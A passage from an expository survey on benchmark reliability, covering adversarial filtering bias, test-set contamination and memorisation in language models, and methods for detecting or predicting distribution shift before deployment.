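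Language tests show similar jumps. When SWAG, a filtered multiple-choice test of common sense, was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Taori and colleagues point out that BERT, a new language model, reached 86% two months later. BERT was also a large advance on unfiltered tests, so the filtering doesn't explain the whole jump.

### Eighteen reference models

The choice of reference model can change the ranking of the others. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the examples that were left. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on features from the reference model, removes the test examples that enough of them get right, and repeats until it finds few more to remove.

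Filtering with a stronger reference model generally lowered all models' scores. Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the inference test MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%.

The ranking also changed with the reference model. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters distorted it badly, while on two tests of common sense, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Some of this instability is noise, because a few examples can change the order when all the models score between 35% and 45%.

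Nearly every tested model that came from the same pretrained model as the filter fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain such a one-sided change.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a particular model. In its last two rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large, the model the writers had targeted, scored clearly below it. A model that couldn't do the task would still guess right about a third of the time, so a score below chance suggests that the selection worked against RoBERTa-large in particular.

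### Why filtering collects doubtful labels

A reference model can disagree with a label because the label is wrong. Suppose 2% of the labels in a pool are wrong and the reference model never predicts any of those wrong labels. If it errs on 10% of the correctly labelled examples, the filter keeps 11.8% of the pool, and 17% of what it keeps is mislabelled. If a stronger reference model errs on only 2% of the correctly labelled examples, about half of the filtered set is mislabelled.

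Phang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this on MNLI and SNLI. When the reference model was stronger, annotators had agreed less on the examples left after filtering. They could not determine whether these examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Several recent tests of language models also use filtering. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions from experts in more than a hundred subjects. Contributors had to check each question against leading models before submitting it. If the question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, at most one model could get it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

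The table shows accuracy at release on the questions without images.

| Model | Used to filter questions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% |

The filtering models score above zero partly because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. The 5.6-point gap between o3-mini and o1 probably overstates the difference in ability, since o1 was used to reject questions and o3-mini was not. Grok 2 wasn't used to reject questions either, but this didn't raise its score much, as one would expect if it gets wrong most of the questions that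 the strongest filtering model gets wrong.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by the end of 2025. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares language models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original as a legacy evaluation.

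Disputed answers will make high scores on the original exam harder to interpret. After two rounds of checking, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

### Using other models as filters

Filtering with models that won't be tested can reduce the bias. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The FACTS Leaderboard* for FACTS Parametric, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. They kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong, then tested 15 proprietary models, which scored from 16% to 76%.

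This removes the direct penalty on the tested models, but the trend still bends. If errors are nested, meaning that a weaker model misses every question a stronger one misses, any model no stronger than the best of the five still scores zero. The filter can also lower some tested models' scores more than others' if their errors resemble those of the open-weight models.

Another selection step may have helped Gemini models on FACTS Parametric. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated provisional answers using web search, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions for which Wikipedia supported its answer. Human annotators later checked these answers but never saw the questions already removed. Gemini models have the two highest scores, though this may only reflect greater factual knowledge.

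FACTS Search, another part of the leaderboard, shows what may happen without separate filters. It tests how well models answer questions using web search, and Cheng and colleagues used Gemini models to remove easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first or second on the other three parts but 13th of 15 on this one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the final filter, came last. The filtering could explain these low ranks, but so could weaker search skills, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro came first.

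Phang and colleagues suggest combining several reference models, so that no single model loses the most accuracy. This takes more work and doesn't solve the problem of disputed labels.

Filtering can also fail to remove a shortcut. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions filtered to remove any that a model could answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also with the question hidden.

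The paper recommends publishing the score each model gets without seeing the question, minus the score its preference for certain answer positions would produce. This correction matters because Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question just by choosing option A on 92% of the items, and option A was correct on 29% of the items.

### A test for filtering bias

Phang and colleagues' comparison can be used to test for this bias. Researchers rank the models on the full pool, filter the pool with one of the models, and rank them all again on the examples that remain. If filtering makes the test harder, but not especially so for the model used to filter, that model's rank should stay about the same.

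Repeating the test with a second reference model of similar strength helps rule out noise. Suppose model A scores 25% and model B 38% on a set filtered with A, and the scores swap when B is the filter. Each model then scores lower on the set filtered with it, so neither result shows that one model is better. This test requires the rejected candidates, so benchmark builders need to keep them.

### What a filtered score can measure

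A filtered test set can reveal weaknesses that models share. DenseNet-121 was not used to build ImageNet-A but scored only about 2% on it, which would be very unlikely if its errors were independent of ResNet-50's. A filtered set can also show whether later models have overcome those weaknesses. It is of little use for comparing models below the bend, which all score near zero, or the reference model with competing models.

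Nor does it measure accuracy on ordinary data. If $k$ is a model's accuracy on the examples that the filter removed and $f$ is its accuracy on those that remain, then its accuracy on the whole pool is

$$a = r\,k + (1 - r)\,f$$

If the reference model is right on 90% of the pool ($r = 0.90$), two models that both score 50% on the filtered set ($f = 50\%$) can fall on either side of it. A model that is right on 99% of the removed examples ($k = 99\%$) has an accuracy of 94.1% on the whole pool, while one with $k = 90\%$ has only 86%. Also testing models on a random sample of the removed examples would give an estimate of $k$, and therefore of accuracy on the whole pool.

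## How does contamination move language models off the line?

Filtering a test set against a model lowers that model's score, whereas contamination raises it. Suppose a model would get a share $a$ of a test's questions right without help, but has memorised the answers to a random share $q$ of them. Its score on the old test is then

$$\text{old score} = a + q\,(1 - a)$$

Suppose a language model would answer a fraction $a$ of a benchmark's questions correctly without contamination, but it has memorized the answers to a random fraction $q$ of them. Its benchmark accuracy rises by $q(1 - a)$, while its accuracy on fresh questions of the same kind is still $a$. On a plot of fresh accuracy against benchmark accuracy, its point therefore moves right by $q(1 - a)$ and ends up below the line that uncontaminated models follow.

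Memorising 20% of the answers raises a model's score by 12 points if it would otherwise get 40%, but by only 1 point if it would otherwise get 95%. A model that is already close to perfect therefore can't show a large gap, however much of the test was in its training data.

Contamination inflates a model's old score and leaves the fresh one accurate, unlike a real change of data, where the old score is accurate but the model does worse on new inputs.

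If every model loses accuracy on the fresh test, the fresh questions may simply be harder, as they were in the rebuilt image test sets. Shared contamination can produce a similar picture, however. If all the models have memorised the same share $q$, then

$$\text{fresh score} = \frac{\text{old score} - q}{1 - q}$$

This is an exact line, with a slope of 1.25 for $q = 20\%$. Models can therefore fall on a tight line even when they are contaminated, and a drop they all share could have another cause. To distinguish contamination from other causes of the drop, researchers need to give both tests to people or uncontaminated models.

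### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test, GSM1k, to match it. Human annotators, working without language models, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any with conflicting answers. From the rest, the team selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

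They then checked the match in three ways:

- Annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- Two language models trained on text from before 2021 scored about the same on both tests.

The check with old models is weak because one of them, GPT-2, got less than 1% right on either test, so its scores could hardly show a difference in difficulty. Some strong models scored slightly higher on GSM1k, which is better evidence and suggests that the new problems are no harder.

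The table shows some of the results. The last column applies the formula for memorised answers to each gap.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | Memorised share that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 12% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 29% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 20% |
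| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | 25% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | None |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the old test than on the new one. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern less strongly, and the leading models of the time hardly showed it. The gaps have standard errors of about 1 to 2 points, so the smallest could be due to chance.

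Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either came from more careful developers or reasoned well enough not to need memorised answers. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large had no gap while most smaller Mistral models did, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only its largest model. The last column supports part of this argument, since a similar memorised share would explain both the gap for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and the much larger one for Yi-6B-Chat. However, memorisation could add few correct answers for Llama, so its estimated share of 14% has a standard error of about 11 points.

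A large gap did not mean that a model had only memorised answers. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

### Signs of memorisation

A model usually gives text from its training data a higher probability than similar text it has not seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average log-probability per character that each model gave to the GSM8K test set. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (their abstract wrongly presents this figure as a squared correlation).

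The relationship between a model's log-probability on the test and its accuracy gap is modest, and some models do not fit it at all. The two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest log-probabilities, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models gave the test a high probability but had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low log-probability. Its training used a second model to score each step of a solution, and those scores may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the questions.

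Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training problems that closely resemble GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

### Known doses of test data

Researchers can show the effect of contamination directly by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text). In 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps, they replaced the ordinary text with questions and answers from three benchmarks. They then tested the models on the same questions, using both the template from training and a new one in which a professor poses the question during a lecture.

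The table shows the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and for 5,000 questions from MMLU.

| Doses of test data | ARC-Easy, same template | ARC-Easy, new template | MMLU, same template | MMLU, new template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.7% | 53.5% | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 57.9% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 68.2% | 63.0% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 | 84.1% | 71.7% | 62.1% | 54.0% |

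Sixteen doses make up 0.16% of the training steps, but they raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by 32 points in the familiar template and 18 in the new one. Part of the gain therefore depended on the surrounding words, but more than half remained when the template changed. Smaller models memorised less. A model with 135 million parameters needed 16 doses to gain about 6 points on MMLU, while the 1-billion-parameter model needed four.

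Sander and colleagues did not test the models on fresh questions, so their experiment measures how far contamination moves a point to the right, but not whether the extra training also moved it up a little.

Real training data contain unknown amounts of test material. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of web text for 24 benchmarks and found notable overlap with 12. The highest overlap was 40%, for the reading test SQuAD. But for reading tests they searched only for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match doesn't show that the web text also contained the answers. Developers may also remove matching text before training.

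Exact matching misses paraphrases, so some developers now combine several checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

### Training on the test task

Training can raise a benchmark score even when the training data contains none of the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). For example, a developer might add multiple-choice exercises to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate version that ranks web documents by similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10%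 of the text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading. They tested 56 base models, which are language models without further training to follow instructions. They described each model's accuracy $A$ by

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat chance, and $r$ is chance accuracy. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same computation. The difference was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

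They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it again. The practice data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

Before this adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterwards, the three families had similar accuracy for the same amount of computation.

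An experiment with question formats suggests that memorised answers were not the main cause. Researchers usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each answer, without listing the options in the question. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the options from MMLU nearly eliminated the newer models' lead there. If they had memorised MMLU's answers, some of that lead should have remained after the format changed. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, much of the gain did remain after a change of format.

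A test like GSM1k is poor at detecting this kind of training. Training on school mathematics can raise accuracy on both old and new problems, so the model's point moves up along the line instead of away from it. The point moves mainly to the right only if the fresh test uses a different format.

### How far the adjustment can be trusted

The adjustment's result depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Many benchmarks have no suitable practice set.

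Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to train the model first on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the official answers. In the second stage, the model receives a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Changing the first question changed MATH-500 accuracy by less than 1 point.

Wang and Heckel collected published results in which versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training were on average 27 points more accurate than the base model. The lead almost disappeared after they gave all the models the same preparation, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage.

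Wang and Heckel attribute most of the original lead to familiarity with the task. But the preparation resembles the training that some other versions had already received, and it may have taught the base model to reason better. They showed that the gains carried over to questions left out of the preparation, which rules out simple memorisation but not real learning. Equal scores after the preparation therefore don't prove that the models were equally capable before it.

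### Rewording competition problems

An easier check is to reword the old questions and see whether scores fall. MathConstruct is a set of 121 olympiad-level problems that require a model to build an object, such as a matrix with certain properties. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rephrase the problems and compared 12 models on the two versions. Only o1-mini's score changed noticeably, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points. With 12 models, a change that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, and it did not affect o1-mini's rank.

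Balunović and colleagues conclude that contamination was minimal, which is plausible because they had also changed many of the original competition problems. But a model that has memorised a solution may still produce it when the wording changes, so their contamination check mainly detects memory of the exact text. They also didn't check o1 and o3-mini, the two most accurate models in the study.

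Changing the numbers in a problem is a stronger test. MathConstruct includes several variations of most problems. The best model in the original study, o3-mini, solved 60.5% of the variations on average but solved every variation of only 41.3% of the problems. A gap like this can arise without memorisation, since a model with an independent 80% chance of solving each of four variations would solve all four only 41% of the time.

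### Whether a fall after the cut-off date shows contamination

Some benchmarks keep adding new questions so that researchers can compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cut-off. LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems, and earlier work found that accuracy was lower on problems from after the cut-off. Many researchers treat such a drop as a sign that models had memorised older problems.

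*Test of Time* shows how easily rewording questions can remove this sign. A language model, o4-mini, reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024 so that the same algorithm still solved each one. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear fall after their cut-offs. On multiple-choice questions about news events, three models lost between 1.0 and 7.6 points after their cut-offs. Rewording reduced the loss for two of them, and the third, GPT-4, gained 2.8 points instead.

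These results undermine the conclusion that a model with steady accuracy has clean training data. They do not rule out contamination as a cause of the original fall. If models had memorised the older problems, rewording could have removed their advantage on them.

*Test of Time* supports this with 40 scientific papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published that data. For each paper, the researchers estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers to questions about it. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a language model had written from the same papers. Training on a source can therefore have little detectable influence on a model's answers when the questions transform the source's text.

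Accuracy can also fall without contamination, because the facts have changed since the cut-off or the newer questions are harder. On the mathematics and physics questions written by a language model, accuracy was instead 2.2 points higher on average after the cut-off, and the researchers suggest that some recent papers may have produced easier questions.

### Telling the explanations apart

Testing a model on old and fresh questions, each in original and reworded form, tells some explanations apart, but not all. The scores in the table are invented.

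| Cause | Old | Old, reworded | Fresh | Fresh, reworded | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the exact wording | 78% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Whether other rewordings give the same result |
| Memory that survives rewording | 78% | 78% | 70% | 70% | Clean models have no gap |
| Harder fresh questions | 78% | 78% | 70% | 70% | Clean models have the same gap |
| Unfamiliar format in the fresh test | 78% | 78% | 70% | 70% | The gap shrinks after practice with the format |
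| Sensitivity to wording | 78% | 70% | 78% | 70% | Clean models also lose accuracy after rewording |

Clean models are most useful for comparison if they are about as accurate as the suspected model, because the effect of harder questions can depend on accuracy. If similar clean models lose 3 points on the fresh test and the suspected model loses 8, only the extra 5 points need another explanation. This comparison is hard to make for recent models because few developers publish their training data. People can take both tests instead, as they did for GSM1k, but questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

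Grading can also create a gap if a model gives correct answers in a form the grading program doesn't recognise. Zhang and colleagues had people grade such answers for some of the models and found no major change in the results.

Watermarking gives more direct evidence, but benchmark creators have to plan for it before release. Sander and colleagues used a language model to rephrase each question with a slight preference for words on a secret list. A model trained on these questions predicts words from the list more often than expected by chance. After four exposures to the test data, the model's MMLU score had risen by 5 points, and the evidence of contamination was strong, with a p-value of about two in a million. On the smaller ARC-Challenge, the score had risen by 3 points, but the p-value was an inconclusive 0.06. A developer who wanted to hide the contamination could also weaken the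 watermark by rephrasing the questions again before training.

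## Can the kind of shift be identified before deployment?

Before release, a developer can search a model's training data for traces of contamination. For most other kinds of shift, the evidence is in data the developer doesn't have yet. What they can learn before deployment depends on whether they have only source data, also have some unlabelled examples from the new setting (perhaps from a trial run), or have a few labelled examples as well.

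### Source data alone

Source data can't show which kind of shift will occur, because any kind could follow the same training set. But if the developer already knows the kind of shift, source data may show how much it will reduce a particular model's accuracy.

In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) used a regression to predict how much 13 detectors of satellite navigation interference would drop in score under a simulated shift. In that shift, four types of interference became weaker and so harder to detect. Each detector's score was the probability that it ranks a random disturbed signal above a random clean one. The regression used statistics from the source data, such as how far a detector's outputs for clean and disturbed signals overlapped.

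The predictions had an R-squared of 0.47 for detectors left out of the fitting and 0.46 for types of interference left out. Part of this fit arises because the source score is both a predictor and one term of the loss. Without the source score, the values were 0.34 and 0.27. The typical error for a new detector, 0.028, was also larger than the average loss, about 0.024.

The best R-squared on field recordings was 0.11, for new detectors in a large outdoor test. R-squared for new types of attack in the same test was −0.25, worse than always predicting the average loss. In another set of recordings, detectors did worse than chance against the most powerful counterfeit signals, which looked healthier than the genuine ones. This reversal did not occur in the simulation.

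Such forecasts also need more than source data. Baweja fitted the regression to losses observed in other detectors, so someone must already have measured a similar shift.

### Why unlabelled data leave the answer open

Suppose the developer also has unlimited unlabelled examples from the new setting. In a task with two classes, one labelling rule might give each input $x$ the correct label $g(x)$, either 0 or 1, while the opposite rule gives $1 - g(x)$. Both rules are consistent with the unlabelled examples. If a model's answers match the first rule on a share $a$ of the inputs, its accuracy is $a$ under that rule and $1 - a$ under the opposite rule.

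Any method that uses only the source data and the unlabelled inputs gives the same estimate $e$ in both cases. The larger of its two possible errors is therefore

$$\max\big(|e - a|,\ |e - (1 - a)|\big) \ \ge\ \frac{|2a - 1|}{2}$$

With $a = 90\%$, every estimate is at least 40 points off in one of the two cases. The opposite rule also reverses the models' ranking, so without further assumptions, unlabelled data can't even show whether the line slopes up or down.

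Reversing every label is unrealistic, but the argument also applies to a rule that changes only some labels, such as the earlier rule about insults between friends. Accuracy on the affected inputs can change without any change in the unlabelled data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with exact knowledge of the source distribution and the new input distribution, one can work out the accuracy of every possible classifier only if one's assumptions leave a single possible $P(y \mid x)$ for the new data. If two versions remained possible, a classifier could predict 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first makes it less likely. This classifier would be less accurate under the first version, so its accuracy would depend on which version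 is true.

Assuming either covariate shift or label-proportion shift can be enough to determine $P(y \mid x)$, but the same data may fit both assumptions. Suppose half the patients in a hospital's source data are ill, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill patients and 30% of the others. A model that predicts illness when, and only when, there is a shadow has an ID accuracy of 80%. At a new hospital, 36% of X-rays show a shadow, compared with 60% in the source data.

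| Assumed shift | What stays fixed | Implied share of ill patients | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-proportion shift | How often ill and healthy patients have a shadow | 10% | 72% |
| Covariate shift | How often patients with and without a shadow are ill | 35% | 83% |

One assumption implies a loss of 8 points and the other a gain of 3. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions. In their example, both assumptions give the same accuracy if the classes are equally common in the source data and the classifier's threshold is midway between them. Because of a sign error in their proof, Garg and colleagues state that the assumptions disagree for every classifier. The general result doesn't depend on this example.

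Even knowing that $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed may not help if the new inputs never occurred in the source data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The source data contain every second point, always with label 0, and the new data contain the points in between, always with label 1. The two sets of inputs look almost identical and no point changes its label, but a model that has learned to answer 0 is always wrong on the new data.

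There is a proof that, without labels from the new data, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed even when the shift is covariate and the new inputs are similar to the old ones. The same problem arises with photographs because an exact arrangement of pixels almost never recurs. Knowing that the shift is covariate therefore does little to help predict the labels of new photographs unless similar photographs also tend to have the same label.

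### Detecting a change in the inputs

Unlabelled data can still show that the inputs have changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing for this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The best method overall ran old and new pictures through an ordinary classifier and compared the probabilities it gave to each class. For each class, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of these probabilities:

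$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_{\text{source}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each test uses a stricter threshold, 0.5% instead of 5%. The table shows how often the method detected a shift.

| Change | 100 new pictures | 1,000 new pictures | 10,000 new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
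| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Fewer or no pictures of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |

These rates are averages over versions in which the change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the pictures concerned. The last row shows a shift in label proportions, which was hard to detect even with 1,000 pictures.

An alarm doesn't identify the kind of shift, because a classifier's outputs can change when the class proportions change or when the pictures themselves do. It also doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. In one experiment, the source pictures showed objects from one range of angles and the new pictures from the opposite range. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new pictures. The test even found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the training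 sixes lean slightly further to the right.

In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise several visible factors in simple artificial pictures, such as shape, size and position, then tested each factor separately to find out which had changed. This identified changes in size and position that tests on a shape classifier's outputs mostly missed. A similar test could show that backgrounds have changed, which would suggest a missing or reversed cue. But the method needs training pictures labelled for every factor, and it can't show whether the correct answers have changed.

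### Tests for harmful shifts

Some newer tests try to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, developed one called CALD for tabular foundation models. It has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled source examples, called the anchor, and record the model's predictions for a batch of new, unlabelled examples.
2. Briefly train the last part of the model to answer correctly on the anchor while changing its predictions for the new batch.
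3. Measure the model's loss on the anchor.
4. Compare this loss with those from the same procedure on batches of source data, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

If the new batch resembles the source data, changing the model's predictions on the batch tends to worsen its predictions on the anchor. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model can change its predictions on the batch with less effect on the anchor, so the anchor loss is lower.

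Across 14 datasets and two foundation models, CALD did at least as well as earlier methods on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rates for their main comparison using known shifted data, which a developer wouldn't have before deployment. Their proof that harmful shifts lower the anchor loss also covers only very severe shifts. They checked the proof's main condition on ten benchmarks, and none satisfied it.

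A more basic limit of CALD is that it cannot reliably detect a pure change of labelling rule, which leaves the inputs unchanged. When the inputs have not changed, the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen alarm level and $K$ is the number of source batches used for comparison. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $K = 99$, CALD would raise an alarm at most 6% of the time, even if every correct label had reversed.

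### Agreement on the line

A developer with several models can also measure each pair's agreement, which is how often the two models give the same answer. This requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) plotted each pair's agreement on shifted data against its agreement on ID data. When the accuracies of neural networks followed a line, their agreements did too, usually with almost the same slope and offset.

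| Shifted data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R-squared, accuracy | R-squared, agreement | Average error of predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
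| Camelyon17-WILDS (tumour slides) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 5.5 points |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animal photographs) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 5.0 points |

A weak line for agreement therefore warned that ID accuracy would be a poor guide on the last two datasets. Where the line is strong, its slope and offset can turn ID accuracy into a prediction. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an offset of −0.205 on the probit scale. A model with 95% ID accuracy should then have a shifted accuracy of

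$$\Phi(0.857 \times 1.645 - 0.205) = \Phi(1.205) \approx 88.6\%$$

The line fitted to the models' true accuracies gives 87.9%. The errors in the table come from a refined version that also uses each model's agreement with the others on the shifted data.

The method can use saved states from the training of a single network instead of many separately trained models. When Baek and colleagues tried this, the average errors were 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But the slopes matched only for neural networks. The link between agreement and accuracy is also an empirical observation that may not hold for every shift, and they don't claim it does.

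### Why agreement misses a new labelling rule

The agreement between models $f$ and $f'$ is the probability that $f(x) = f'(x)$, so it does not depend on the correct label $y$. If only the labelling rule changes, every model gives the same answers as before, and every pair has the same agreement on old and new data. The points lie exactly on the diagonal, so the method predicts that no model will lose accuracy.

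Under the opposite labelling rule, a model with 90% ID accuracy would have a predicted accuracy of 90% but an actual accuracy of 10%. On the probit scale, the agreement line would have a slope of 1 and the accuracy line a slope of −1, both with a perfect fit. If the inputs change along with the rule, agreement can reflect only the change in the inputs.

A reversed cue can cause the same error when models rely on the same cue. In the earlier example with coloured digits, two models that always follow colour agree on every picture before and after the reversal, even though their accuracy collapses. The overestimates that Liang and colleagues found fit this pattern.

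### How accuracy predictors compare across shifts

Other methods use a model's confidence. In one, called average thresholded confidence (ATC), Garg and colleagues choose a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence above it equals the model's ID accuracy. They then use the share of new examples above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. On four tests built from ImageNet, ATC's predictions were off by an average of 4 to 10 points when the new pictures showed subgroups of each class seen in training, and 7 to 18 points when they showed subgroups absent from training.

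In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such predictors on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance across models. The table shows results for ATC, agreement and COTT, which compares a model's predictions on new data with the class proportions in the source data. The last column shows how many of the ten predictors had a correlation above 0.7.

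| Shifted data | Main change | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Predictors above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| ImageNet-A | Adversarial filtering | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
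| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
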